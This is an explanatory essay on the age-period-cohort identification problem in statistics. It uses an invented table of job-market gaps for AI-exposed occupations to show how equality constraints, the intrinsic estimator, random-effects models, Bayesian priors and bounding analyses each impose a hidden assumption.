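McKenzie (2006) proves in *Disentangling Age, Cohort and Time Effects in the Additive Model* that researchers can estimate second differences of all three effects without any assumption about the slopes. Using this method on Mexican data, he found a sudden break in the period effects at the time of the peso crisis. Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen (2008) call these second differences accelerations. In *Identification of the age-period-cohort model and the extended chain-ladder model*, they build the whole model from them so that no part of it depends on an arbitrary choice.

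### A break after November 2022

This matters for AI because ChatGPT arrived on a known date. If it changed the job market quickly, the trends should bend around then. The next table extends the invented trends back to 2018 and gives three versions of 2026. In one, the old trends continue. In another, everyone in exposed occupations is 8 points worse off than the trends imply, and in the third, only 22-year-olds are. The survey takes place in spring, so the 2022 column comes before ChatGPT.

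| Age | 2018 | 2022 | 2026, no break | 2026, everyone hit | 2026, only 22-year-olds hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −10 | −12 | −14 | −22 | −22 |
| 26 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −16 | −8 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −10 | −2 |

When everyone is hit, the row for 26-year-olds goes −4, −6, −16, so the period and cohort bends add up to −8. The 2022 column goes −12, −6, 0, so the age and cohort bends add up to 0. People born in 1996 go from −10 at 22 to −6 at 26 and −10 at 30, so the age and period bends add up to −8. The period bend must therefore be −8 and the other two 0. We still cannot recover the period slope before or after ChatGPT from the data, but we can recover the difference between the two.

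When only 22-year-olds are affected, the same three lines through the middle of the table are straight. The whole break is in one corner cell, and the people in it are the only 22-year-olds observed after ChatGPT and also the only people in the table born in 2004. In the standard model, an age effect for 22-year-olds would also appear in 2018 and 2022, and a period effect for 2026 would also appear at ages 26 and 30. Only the effect of being born in 2004 can change that cell alone, so the model attributes the 8 points to birth cohort.

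It would do so even if the true cause was a problem that people have at 22 and no longer have by 26. Luo and Hodges object to the model because it has no term for being 22 in a particular year. Adding such terms does not solve the problem. According to Fosse and Winship, each added interaction between age, period and cohort leaves one more quantity that the data cannot determine.

So the data can show that something happened to young people in exposed occupations after November 2022, but not whether it was tied to their age or their birth cohort. The 2030 survey would help, because people born in 2004 will then be 26. A gap of −10, the value expected from the old trends, would mean that they had caught up, and a gap of −18 would mean that they had not.

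Data on the most recent cohort alone cannot separate age effects from cohort effects. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with loans. If few recent mortgage borrowers have defaulted, the loans may be safer or the borrowers may not have had time to default. A shock such as the 2008 housing crisis also reaches loans issued in different years at different ages, so its effect can look like a difference between cohorts.

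The comparison that many AI studies use, the triple difference, has the same limit. It takes the change in the gap for young workers and subtracts the change for older workers. With only 22-year-olds hit, the result is −10 − (−2) = −8 for ages 22 and 30 between 2022 and 2026. With no break it is −2 − (−2) = 0, whichever story is true, so the slopes drop out completely. This is a real advantage. In the standard model, the age and period effects also drop out, and what remains is

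(effect of birth in 2004 − effect of birth in 2000) − (effect of birth in 1996 − effect of birth in 1992)

A nonzero triple difference therefore means either that the cohort pattern is nonlinear or that the year affected young and older workers differently, but it cannot show which.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calculate a triple difference in log employment from US administrative records. Between the year before ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, the ratio of employment in exposed industries to employment in other industries fell by about 16% among workers aged 22–24, relative to the same ratio among workers aged 35–44. Meng and Chen say they cannot separate people entering work for the first time from young people who already had jobs, so the role of career stage is also unclear.

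Detecting a break also requires knowing the trend before it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. By November 2022 the more exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, and the later decline took them below it. A researcher who estimates the earlier trend from 2018 to 2022 may therefore measure a different break from one who starts in 2021.

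### Wide age bands and short periods

The invented table uses four-year steps for both age and time, but the payroll data are monthly, with age bands ranging from four years (22–25) to twenty (50–69). Gascoigne and Smith (2021), in *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models*, show that when age bands are wider than the periods, some of the curvature is no longer identified either.

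If a study uses four-year age bands and yearly data, we can add a wave that repeats every four years to the period effects and subtract the same wave from the cohort effects without changing any cell. The wave could be +1 in 2023, 0 in 2024, −1 in 2025, 0 in 2026 and +1 again in 2027. In any one year, the typical birth year in each age band is exactly four years earlier than in the next younger band, so the wave has the same value for every band. The amount subtracted for birth year therefore cancels the amount added for the year. When Gascoigne and Smith fitted a standard model to simulated data of this kind, the estimated period effects rose and fell in a regular cycle that came from the method.

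Their remedy is to penalise wiggly curves. This works well when the true pattern is smooth, but it could blur a sudden break, which is what an AI study most needs to detect. Another option is to compare only years that are as far apart as the age bands are wide, such as 2018, 2022 and 2026 for four-year bands. The wave is at the same point in all three years, so it drops out. Okubo similarly finds that in surveys that recruit new members every few years, second differences taken at that spacing are still identified under certain conditions. However, this leaves a study with three or four years of data after ChatGPT almost nothing to compare.

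### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Comparing exposed occupations with others does not solve the problem, because it removes the effects of getting older or being born later only if they are the same in both groups. The exposure gap is already such a comparison, and all three explanations fit it.

Gowen, Fosse and Winship (2023) explain in *Cross-Group Differences in Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* why comparing two groups does not separate the slopes. If a researcher subtracts one group's table of ages by years from the other's, the differences have their own age, period and cohort slopes, connected by the same identity. Suppose the share of job-seekers who find work has age, period and cohort slopes of 10, −5 and 1 in exposed occupations, and 4, −3 and 1 in other occupations. Subtracting gives 6, −2 and 0, which is the no-cohort story. But by the rule with t = −6, slopes of 4,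 1 and −5 fit the same data for the exposed occupations equally well. Subtracting the other occupations' slopes from these gives 0, 4 and −6, which is the no-age story.

Subtracting does remove effects the two groups share, such as a recession that affects both kinds of work equally or better schooling that helps all later-born people equally. It can also help with sudden events. Yin and colleagues prove, in their model of outcomes that take years to arrive, that a calendar shock can be separated from a change between cohorts if the shock affects some groups differently from others.

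Gowen and colleagues applied their method to the pay gap between American men and women, using earnings from 1975 to 2018 for almost two million full-time workers aged 25 to 64. Even with this much data, they could identify only combinations of the slopes. Within a cohort, women's pay relative to men's fell by only about 0.2% per ten years of age. At a given age, it rose by about 8.7% for each ten years later that a cohort was born. This rise could come from women born later doing better, changes across society that helped women of all ages, or both.

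A researcher can get a single answer by assuming that one of the three effects is the same in both groups. Gowen and colleagues call this the equality-of-effects assumption, and they think it needs both a strong theoretical reason and curved patterns that look the same in both groups. They accept that it may be reasonable in some medical research, such as comparing lung disease deaths between men in England and men in Wales, who probably age in much the same way. They reject it for pay, because having children affects women's earnings over the life course differently from men's, and because men's and women's pay did not show the same curved patterns for age, period or cohort.

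The assumption is even harder to defend for AI and work, because each version of it rules out a claim the study is supposed to test. If cohort effects are equal, being born later makes no more difference in exposed jobs than in other jobs, which contradicts the claim that a generation raised with AI will do better in exposed jobs. If age effects are equal, being young cannot be a special disadvantage in exposed jobs. If period effects are equal, exposed jobs have followed the same course as all others since ChatGPT came out, apart from differences between age groups and cohorts.

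## Methods that return a single answer

Many published studies report separate age, period and cohort slopes. To get them, the researchers had to add one piece of information that a table of ages by years does not contain, either by choosing an assumption or by using a method with one built in. Running each method on the invented table of exposure gaps shows which assumption it adds. Every method fits the nine cells perfectly, so any difference between the answers comes from the method.

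Each triple below gives the age, period and cohort slopes, in that order, in percentage points per four-year step. The no-cohort story is (6, −2, 0), the no-period story is (4, 0, −2) and the no-age story is (0, 4, −6).

### Setting two categories equal

One of the oldest methods is the equality constraint, which gives two neighbouring categories the same effect. A researcher might assume that being 26 has the same effect as being 22, once year and birth cohort are accounted for. The age slope is then zero, and the answer is (0, 4, −6). Assuming equal period effects for 2022 and 2026 gives (4, 0, −2), and assuming equal cohort effects for people born in 1996 and 2000 gives (6, −2, 0).

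Because the invented trends are straight, it does not matter which two ages or years the researcher sets equal, but it matters a great deal once a trend bends. In the version of the table that runs from 2018 to 2026, everyone in exposed occupations is suddenly 8 points worse off in 2026. Setting 2018 and 2022 equal gives an age slope of 4, a cohort slope of −2, and a period effect that drops by 8 points after 2022. Setting 2022 and 2026 equal gives an age slope of −4, a cohort slope of −10, and a period effect that rises by 8 points between 2018 and 2022 and then stays the same. Both solutions fit every cell. The second assumes that ChatGPT had no common effect, so the loss looks like a steep decline from one birth cohort to the next.

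Bell warns that people often impose such constraints without noticing. The software will return an answer if they merely put ages 18 and 19 into one category, or if they group birth years in fives while leaving age and calendar year in single years, as sociologists often do.

Generation labels work the same way. Suppose a researcher replaces birth year in the original table with "Millennial" for people born in 1992 and 1996 and "Gen Z" for those born in 2000, 2004 and 2008. The model now assigns everyone in a generation the same cohort effect, so the cohort slope has to be zero and the answer is (6, −2, 0). The model fits perfectly and shows no difference between the two generations, and it would do so even if the no-age story were true and each cohort started 6 points behind the one before it.

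An equality constraint can be reasonable when there is a good argument for it. Bell's example is a tuberculosis study that gave children aged 5–9 and 10–14 the same age effect, based on theory about the disease. It is harder to think of two ages, years or cohorts that anyone could confidently call equally exposed to AI.

### Period effects without a trend

Economists who study household spending and saving often use a rule that Angus Deaton and Christina Paxson introduced in the 1990s. The period effects must add up to zero and have no trend, so any steady growth counts as an effect of age or birth cohort. The reasoning is that year-to-year changes mostly come from booms and recessions, which average out over time. On the invented table the rule gives (4, 0, −2).

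Assuming a flat period trend is plausible for some subjects. Gelman thought that, for American party loyalty, it made more sense than a flat age trend or an arbitrary restriction on the first or last category. Bell made the same assumption in a study of mental health in the UK. He found that mental health declined throughout life, which he considers more plausible than the pattern without the assumption, where it seemed to worsen until midlife and then improve. He calls this kind of assumption strong, but prefers it to an unstated one.

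The rule is a poor choice for studying AI because it excludes a lasting change that affects workers of all ages, and AI may have caused one. In the version of the table where everyone loses 8 points in 2026, the three period effects have no trend only if the effects for 2018 and 2026 are equal. The age slope is then 0, the cohort slope is −6, and 2022 appears to be a good year, 4 points above 2018 and 2026. Without the 8-point loss, the same rule gives a cohort slope of −2, so a loss that was equal for everyone triples the apparent decline between birth cohorts.

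Deaton himself warned that the rule is dangerous when there are only a few survey years, because it is then hard to tell a trend from a passing shock. Data on AI and work cover only four years since ChatGPT's release.

### The intrinsic estimator

Wenjiang Fu proposed the intrinsic estimator in 2000, and Yang Yang, Kenneth Land and others brought it into sociology and demography. It appeals to researchers because they do not have to choose two categories to treat as equal or a trend to treat as flat. *Moore–Penrose Estimators of Age–Period–Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2018) lists applications including obesity in China, deaths from heart disease, and social trust.

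The method chooses the set of effects that is smallest overall. On the invented table it works as follows:

1. Give each age, year and birth cohort its own effect, measured from the average. If the slopes are α, π and γ, the age effects are −α, 0 and α, the period effects are −π, 0 and π, and the cohort effects are −2γ, −γ, 0, γ and 2γ. The constant is −8 in every story.
2. Leave out the last age, the last year and the last cohort. The effects of each kind add up to zero, so the others determine the missing one.
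3. Treat the remaining numbers as the coordinates of a point and measure its distance from zero. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is 64 + α² + π² + 6γ².
4. Choose the story with the shortest distance.

Every story that fits has α = 6 + t, π = −2 − t and γ = t. Apart from the 64, the squared distance is therefore

(6 + t)² + (2 + t)² + 6t² = 8t² + 16t + 40

This is smallest at t = −1, where it equals 32, so the answer is (5, −1, −1). It equals 40 for both the no-cohort and no-period stories and 232 for the no-age story.

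So the method does have a constraint. Fosse and Winship show that, for a table with three ages and three years and no bends, the slopes must satisfy

α − π + 6γ = 0

and indeed 5 + 1 − 6 = 0. In words, the age slope minus the period slope must equal minus six times the cohort slope. Fosse and Winship know of no social, biological or cultural theory that would lead anyone to expect this. A list of effects can be short without being true.

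The answer also depends on how age, period and cohort effects are coded. Several standard codings give the same fit, but the shortest list of effects differs between them.

| What the list contains | Age | Period | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances from the average, leaving out one category of each kind (the intrinsic estimator) | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Distances from the average, counting every category | 4.86 | −0.86 | −1.14 |
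| Steps between neighbouring categories | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Slopes and bends as separate items | 3.33 | 0.67 | −2.67 |

Depending on the coding, the estimates imply that exposed occupations have become slightly worse for everyone, slightly better, or neither. Fosse and Winship consider the last coding the least bad because its constraint doesn't change with the size of the table or the shape of the bends, but they still don't recommend it for finding the true effects.

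The intrinsic estimator's constraint changes with the size of the table. With five survey years instead of three, the constraint becomes α − 6π + 19γ = 0, and the same invented trends give (5.31, −1.31, −0.69). Fosse and Winship simulated data with true slopes of −2, 4 and 1, which satisfy the constraint for three ages and three periods, so the estimator recovered them. When they increased the number of periods to 1,000 and changed nothing else, the estimates were about −0.5, 2.5 and 2.5. This contradicts the claim that the estimator gets closer to the truth as the number of periods grows.

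The estimated slope depends on bends in the age, period and cohort patterns too. In another of their simulations, changing only how the age pattern bends moved the estimated cohort slope from −1.5 to 3.5, although the true slope was always 1. When there are bends, the estimate also depends on which categories the researcher leaves out. If everyone in the invented table loses 8 points in 2026, the estimated cohort slope is −1.33 with the last categories left out and −1.67 with the first left out.

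Supporters of the method often point out that it is unbiased. As Fosse and Winship explain, "unbiased" in this debate means only that the average estimate across many random samples equals what the same estimator would give for the whole population. An estimator that would give (5, −1, −1) for the whole population is unbiased in this sense even if the true values are (0, 4, −6).

### The dispute over the estimator

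In *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach* (2013), Luo argued that the estimator's constraint is nearly impossible to verify in empirical research and that nobody should use the method to estimate age, period and cohort effects. Yang and Land (2013) replied that they had never presented it as a "holy grail" or "magic bullet" and had been clear about when a model with all three effects is appropriate. Held and Riebler (2013) commented that the identification problem is inescapable, though many people still mistake it for a shortcoming of current statistical methods.

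Luo, Hodges and colleagues (2014) then showed, in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*, that the estimates change a great deal with the coding scheme. According to Fosse and Winship, Land and his co-authors answered that only the coding in which effects add up to zero defines the intrinsic estimator, and that the others produce "pseudo-IE estimators". This is a fair point about the name, but it gives no reason to think that the true effects form the shortest list in that coding and not in another.

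The same disagreement arose over an analysis of American death rates from 1959 to 2009. In *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends*, te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues (2016) criticised the analysis and argued that researchers need a theoretical justification before using the estimator. The team behind the analysis defended its approach in the same journal.

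Yang and Land advise researchers to graph the data first and then use fit statistics to check whether one or two of the three effects describe the data well enough. They recommend using the intrinsic estimator only if all three are needed.

As the three stories show, a model with any two of the effects fits the invented table perfectly. The usual fit statistics, such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, penalise a model for each number it has to estimate. The table has three years but five cohorts, so the model with ages and years needs five numbers, while each of the other two models needs seven. These statistics therefore favour the model without cohorts, but only because a table always has more cohorts than years or ages.

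Fosse and Winship found the same problem in a simulation with 25,000 observations. The true cohort slope was 2 and the cohort pattern had no bends, but both criteria favoured the model without cohorts, which sets that slope to zero.

### Random effects

Another popular approach is the hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or random-effects model. Researchers first used it for groups such as schools, treating each school's effect as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which stops a school with ten pupils from looking extremely good or bad. Yang and Land applied the idea to surveys, grouping people by birth cohort and survey year. The software returns estimates for all three effects without a warning, and some users have concluded that this solves the identification problem.

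Luo and Hodges proved that when only one of the three effects is random, the model sets the slope of that effect to zero. This happens because the software minimises the errors in fitting the data together with a penalty that grows with the squares of the random effects. In the no-period story, the cohort slope is −2, so the five cohort effects are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and their squares add up to 40. Moving the cohort slope into the age and period slopes leaves the fit unchanged and cuts the penalty from 40 to 0, so the software always does it.

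The invented table therefore gives (6, −2, 0) with random cohort effects, (4, 0, −2) with random period effects, and (0, 4, −6) with random age effects. Luo and Hodges also checked the result by computer for every table with 3 to 30 ages and 3 to 30 periods, at seven strengths of the penalty, and the slope was zero each time.

Their real-data examples use the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their lives and opinions since the early 1970s. They fitted six versions of the model to the same answers about political views from 1974 to 2014. When only the age effects were random, Americans became much more conservative over the four decades and age made little difference. When the period and cohort effects were random, people became more conservative as they got older.

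Yang and Land's usual model, which has two random effects, period and cohort, behaves less predictably. Luo and Hodges simulated data in which only birth cohort mattered. The cohort trend had a fixed slope and a bend of varying size, and they generated 100 datasets for each size. The model wrongly attributed the cohort trend to age and period in all 100 datasets with no bend, and was right in all 100 with a large bend. For bends in between, the number of datasets in which it correctly found no period trend went from 6 to 40 to 80, fell to 2, then rose to 90. In these middle cases the calculation can stop at either of two points, and which one it reaches can depend on the software's starting values. Luo and Hodges' simulation suggests that for straight-line data like the invented table, the model would estimate a cohort slope of zero.

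Bell and Kelvyn Jones made a similar criticism of a 2009 study by Eric Reither, Robert Hauser and Yang, which had attributed most of the rise in American obesity to period effects. Bell and Jones simulated data with real cohort trends and found that the hierarchical model tended to attribute them to period effects. Reither, Yang, Land and others replied in 2015 that these simulations used perfectly straight trends and no period effects, and that nobody should use such a model under those conditions. The method did well in their own simulations, which used patterns they considered more realistic.

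The reply is correct that bends help the model, as Luo and Hodges also found. However, they help only if the effect with the largest bends also has the steepest slope, which the data cannot confirm. This is a particular concern for AI because, if ChatGPT caused a sudden break in the period effects, a random-effects model would allow for larger period effects in general. The model might then assign more of the older, gradual trends to period, even though those trends may have had nothing to do with AI.

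### Bayesian smoothing

Bayesian models start from a prior, which specifies which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. For an age–period–cohort model, the prior might be that all effects are probably near zero, or that neighbouring categories probably have similar effects, which smooths the curves. The bends in the curves depend mostly on the data, while the slopes depend on both the data and the prior. Where several slopes fit the data equally well, the prior determines the estimate.

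Matsumoto shows how the size of the table affects the answer. Suppose the prior pulls every effect towards zero with equal strength. In the invented table, the squares of the effects add up to 2α² + 2π² + 10γ², because there are more cohorts than ages or years and they spread further from the middle. The prior therefore penalises a cohort slope five times as heavily as an age or period slope of the same size, and the answer is (4.86, −0.86, −1.14). If the prior instead pulls each category towards its neighbour (a random walk prior), the sum is 2α² + 2π² + 4γ² and the answer is (4, 0, −2).

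AI studies often have many ages and few years, which changes the weights again. Suppose a table has 40 single ages and five years, 2022 to 2026, with the same slopes per step as the small table. Under the prior that pulls every effect towards zero, the weights are 5,330 for age, 10 for period and 7,095 for cohort. This prior barely penalises a period slope, and the estimated slopes are about 3.4 for age, 0.6 for period and −2.6 for cohort. The period slope was negative in the small table and is now positive, although the trends in the data are the same.

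Matsumoto tested three Bayesian models on 13 artificial datasets with known slopes, each with ten ages and ten periods. The random-walk model recovered the slopes well in ten cases, but failed in three of the four in which all three effects had slopes. A random-effects model and a close relative of the intrinsic estimator recovered them well in four cases each, and most of their failures came from shrinking a real cohort slope towards zero. However, an effect in these datasets had bends only if it also had a slope, which gave the models information about the slopes that real data may not contain.

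*Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (Jiménez González, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian model to study births in Puerto Rico from 1948 to 2022. The prior favours steady trends, so it does not penalise a straight line, however steep, and cannot determine the slope. The slope comes largely from holding the effects of two neighbouring cohorts, 1948–1952 and 1953–1957, very close to zero, which is almost an equality constraint.

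Jiménez González and colleagues state the restriction and explain that they chose these two cohorts because complete fertility data exist for them. That is a practical reason, but it doesn't show that the two cohorts had the same underlying fertility. They conclude that cohort effects matter more than period effects for the island's falling birth rate, especially for women born from 1963–1967 onwards. A different pair of cohorts could have led to a different conclusion.

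### The flat spot

Labor economists think of pay as the price of a unit of skill multiplied by the number of units a worker has. People add skill through training and practice, but they have less reason to invest in it as retirement gets closer, so economists assume that skill stops growing at some point, usually placed in the fifties. If the pay of a group of workers changes during this "flat spot", the change must come from the price of skill, which is a period effect. James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Christopher Taber used this idea in the 1990s to study wage inequality in the United States, and others have since developed it.

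Formally, the flat spot is an equality constraint on age, applied at the ages where there is reason to believe it. Suppose the invented figures were gaps in pay, in percent, and the survey also covered people in their fifties. People born in 1968 have a pay gap of −3 in 2022, at age 54, and −5 in 2026, at age 58. If their skill has not changed, the price of skill in exposed occupations has fallen by 2 points relative to other work, so the period slope is −2 and the answer is (6, −2, 0). If their gap had stayed at −3, the answer would be (4, 0, −2), and if it had improved to 1, (0, 4, −6). The answer therefore depends on older workers' pay, which a table of young workers does not include.

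The method works only if the price of skill changes by the same amount for young and old workers in the same kind of job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI competes mainly with the textbook knowledge that young workers rely on. If so, AI may well violate this condition.

Suppose that in each four-year step, the price of textbook knowledge in exposed occupations falls by 8 points and the price of experience rises by 2. Young workers' skill still grows by 6 points per step, and birth year has no effect on skill. The pay gap of a young cohort then changes by 6 − 8 = −2 points per step. A researcher using the flat spot finds +2 among older workers and takes this as the price change for everyone, so the falling price of textbook knowledge looks like a loss of skill. The researcher concludes that young workers in exposed jobs lose 4 points of skill per step (−2 − 2) and, because the gap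 at a fixed young age falls by 8 points per step, that each birth cohort is 10 points less skilled than the one before (−8 − 2).

Skill may not be flat late in a career, either. A 56-year-old accountant who learns to use AI well may become more productive within months, while one whose specialty AI takes over may lose skills that took decades to build. Some economists allow for skill to decline at a known rate, such as 1% a year, but nobody knows how fast AI makes skills obsolete. Older workers who lose their jobs and retire also drop out of the pay data, and if AI hurt them most, the pay of those who remain would make skill prices look higher than they are.

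The assumption is safer for the years before ChatGPT, and for occupations where AI changes the value of everyone's work by about the same proportion. Researchers can partly test it by comparing the pay of 52-year-olds and 58-year-olds in the same occupation, which should move together if skill is flat from 50 to 60. If the two diverge after November 2022, something is wrong with the assumption. If they keep moving together, the assumption may still fail for young workers, because the price of experience could have risen equally for both older groups. In payroll data, employment in exposed occupations has changed differently for young and older workers, which is a reason for caution, though pay need not follow employment.

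### Spotting a hidden constraint

A paper that reports separate age, period and cohort trends from data on age and year relies on a constraint, and the name of the method often indicates which kind. If the name includes "hierarchical", "multilevel", "mixed" or "random effects", the reader should check which effects are random and whether their estimates are flat. If it includes "ridge", "smoothing" or "intrinsic", the answer depends on a penalty, and therefore on how the variables are coded and the size of the table.

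If the paper uses none of these methods, the next thing to check is its list of categories. A regression normally leaves out one age, one year and one cohort as reference groups. If a second age, year or cohort is missing, the researcher or the software has set the effects of two categories equal. Luo and Hodges note that some statistical programs automatically drop a column when the model has the identification problem. Using categories of different widths, such as single ages with five-year cohorts or named generations, also sets some effects equal.

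A method can impose a constraint even if papers that use it suggest otherwise. *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C*, a health study, describes its intrinsic estimator results as "not dependent on arbitrary classical constraints". *Population aging and divergent burden trajectories of fall-related spinal cord injury* states that the same estimator removes bias from the choice of reference category. Fosse and Winship's results contradict both descriptions.

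The reason a paper gives for its constraint also matters. Readers can judge and dispute a reason about the subject, such as how tuberculosis affects children or why people stop training before they retire. Good fit, low variance and lack of bias don't single out one answer, because many conflicting answers share them.

Finally, readers can use the rule for shifting the three slopes together to check by hand which of a paper's conclusions its data support. If a paper reports age, period and cohort slopes of (5, −1, −1), then (6, −2, 0) and (3, 1, −3) fit its data equally well. The data don't establish that later-born workers do worse, because the cohort slope is zero in the second set. Nor do they establish that conditions are getting worse for everyone, because the period slope is positive in the third. The data do support a gain of 4 points per step within each cohort, because the age and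 period slopes add up to 4 in all three sets.

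## Narrowing the answer with bounds and measured causes

A researcher who trusts none of these single answers can make weaker assumptions and report the full range of answers consistent with them and the data. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) turned this idea into a procedure for finding these ranges, which are called bounds.

### The procedure on the invented table

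The method has four steps, which the invented table of exposure gaps can illustrate:

1. Estimate the combinations of slopes that the data identify. In the table, the age slope plus the period slope is 4, and the period slope plus the cohort slope is −2.
2. Draw the line of possible solutions. With the period slope on the horizontal axis and the age slope on the vertical axis, every solution lies on one straight line, along which the age slope falls by 1 whenever the period slope rises by 1. The cohort slope is always 6 less than the age slope, so a second vertical scale, shifted by 6, shows it on the same graph.
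3. State assumptions about the size, sign or shape of the effects. Each assumption rules out part of the line.
4. Report the part that is left, as a range for each slope.

A researcher might assume that the gap does not worsen with age, so the age slope is zero or more, and that later cohorts do no better than earlier ones, so the cohort slope is zero or less. The researcher might also assume that exposed jobs are not getting better for everyone, so the period slope is zero or less.

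| Assumptions | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap does not worsen with age | 0 or more | 4 or less | −6 or more |
| Later cohorts do no better | 6 or less | −2 or more | 0 or less |
| Both of these | 0 to 6 | −2 to 4 | −6 to 0 |
| Both, and period slope not positive | 4 to 6 | −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 |

With two assumptions, the range runs from the no-age story to the no-cohort story, so the researcher still cannot tell whether exposed jobs are getting better or worse for everyone. The third assumption, that the period slope is zero or less, means that getting older narrows the gap by at least 4 points per step. This rules out the no-age story and makes the separate assumption about age unnecessary.

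Assuming the sign of one slope limits each slope's range at only one end. A second sign assumption closes the ranges only if it cuts the line from the opposite end. The age and cohort slopes rise together along the line while the period slope falls, so assuming that neither the age slope nor the cohort slope is negative implies only that the age slope is at least 6, the period slope is at most −2 and the cohort slope is at least 0.

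### Which assumptions an AI researcher could defend

The assumption about age is plausible, at least between 22 and 30. If AI has more trouble with what people learn through practice, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, workers in exposed jobs should become safer as they gain experience. The assumption would be harder to defend for workers in their fifties, who may be slower to retrain. The payroll data cannot confirm it, because comparing workers of different ages in a single year measures the age slope minus the cohort slope.

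The assumption about cohorts is much harder to justify, because a study testing whether people who grew up with AI do better in exposed jobs cannot begin by assuming that they do not. The assumption about the calendar trend is also open to dispute. AI could make the work of exposed occupations cheaper, and customers might then buy so much more of it that workers of all ages benefit.

If the researcher drops the assumption about cohorts and keeps the other two, the cohort slope can be anything from −2 upwards. An upper limit on how much getting older helps would close the range. With a limit of 8 points per step, for instance, the cohort slope lies between −2 and 2, so later cohorts could be doing better or worse. Since the cohort slope equals the age slope minus 6, the answer depends on whether four more years of life narrow the gap by more than 6 points.

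A wrong assumption affects all three ranges. Suppose the true slopes are 9 for age, −5 for period and 3 for cohort, so that later cohorts do better while exposed jobs deteriorate quickly for everyone. These slopes match every cell of the table. A researcher who makes all three assumptions would still report that jobs are deteriorating by at most 2 points per step, when the true figure is 5, and the ranges for age and cohort would also exclude the true slopes. More data would not reveal the mistake because, as *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* stresses, the identification problem remains whatever the study design.

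Sometimes the data do contradict a set of assumptions. For example, no point on the line for the invented table has both a gap that stays the same or widens with age and later cohorts that do at least as well as earlier ones. A researcher who assumes both must be wrong about at least one, although the table does not show which.

Bounds also help readers who are not ready to choose an assumption, because they show what each one implies. Given this table, if later cohorts do at least as well as earlier ones, exposed jobs must be getting worse for everyone by at least 2 points per step. Each cohort must do at least 2 points worse than the one before it if those jobs are getting better for everyone.

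### Assumptions about shape

When the patterns bend, researchers can also make assumptions about their shape, such as that a risk never falls with age or that a trend rises and then falls. Because the data identify the bends, such an assumption limits the slope. Fosse and Winship applied this to American homicide arrests from 1980 to 2012. They assumed that men's arrest rates rise with age until 20–24 and fall afterwards, which left a cohort slope between about −1.5 and 1.4. They then used the spread of crack cocaine to justify assuming that period effects did not fall steadily from the early 1980s to the early 1990s. Combined with the assumed rise in arrests up to ages 20–24, this put the cohort slope between about −1.5 and −0.7. Later cohorts therefore had lower rates under these assumptions, none of which concerned cohorts.

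In studies of AI, the release date of ChatGPT suggests a shape for the period effect. Take the version of the invented table that runs from 2018 to 2026, in which everyone in exposed occupations is suddenly 8 points worse off in 2026. A researcher might assume that there was no general worsening before ChatGPT and has been no general improvement since. The age slope then lies between −4 and 4, and the cohort slope between −10 and −2. Setting the period effects for 2018 and 2022 equal gives one end of each range, and setting those for 2022 and 2026 equal gives the other. If the gap also does not worsen with age, the age slope lies between 0 and 4, the cohort slope between −6 and −2, and the loss that hit everyone after 2022 between 4 and 8 points.

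The assumption about the years before ChatGPT needs its own evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, but this does not show that the period trend was flat. Comparing a workforce with the same mix of ages at two dates measures the period slope plus the cohort slope, so the result could be flat because exposed jobs were improving while later cohorts did worse in them.

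### The gender pay gap in the United States

For the gender pay gap, the identified combinations of slopes showed an almost flat path with age within each cohort and a gain for women of almost 9% per ten birth years at a given age. Gowen and colleagues then used bounds to learn more than these combinations showed.

They first assumed that women's pay falls relative to men's between the late twenties and the early thirties, because having children tends to lower mothers' earnings and raise fathers'. They also assumed that it does not keep falling at every step from the late thirties to the late forties, because older children need less care and mothers can work longer hours or move to better-paid jobs. Finally, they assumed that the period slope is positive, based on anti-discrimination policies and the decline of manufacturing and unions, both of which had supported men's pay.

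The table gives the resulting ranges in log points per ten years, where 0.01 is about 1%. A positive number means women gain relative to men.

| Assumptions | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two about age | −0.031 to 0.116 | −0.118 to 0.029 | 0.054 to 0.202 |
| Adding a positive period slope | −0.031 to −0.002 | 0 to 0.029 | 0.054 to 0.084 |

The cohort slope is positive in both rows, so the conclusion that later-born women did better relative to men does not depend on any assumption about cohorts. Gowen and colleagues recommend this order, starting with the most credible assumption that does not concern the time scale of main interest. Adding a positive cohort slope as a fourth assumption changed nothing. They attribute the slower progress since the 1990s to period effects that stopped helping women and may have begun to hurt them.

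They also tested a stronger assumption, that period effects favoured women more in each five-year interval than in the one before. This would require a period slope above 0.035, but the assumptions about age allow at most 0.029, so the three cannot all be true.

Their main result would hold even if the lower limit on the age slope, −0.031, were wrong by a fairly large amount. For the cohort slope to be zero, the age slope would have to be −0.086, nearly three times as steep. The limit depends on a single change in the estimated age pattern, between the early and late forties, so an unusual change there could distort it. The researchers checked and found that this change was similar to the one before it.

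The study worked well because researchers had spent decades studying how having children affects pay. No comparable body of work exists on how the exposure gap changes with age. The pay data also covered more than forty years, long enough for the bends to narrow the range of possible slopes considerably.

### Digital exclusion in China

*Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* is closer to the subject of AI because it examines who is excluded as a technology spreads. It counts people aged 45 and over as digitally excluded if they do not use the internet. Its three surveys have between about 51,000 and 85,000 observations each and ask about internet use in different ways. The exclusion rates were 87%, 79% and 69%.

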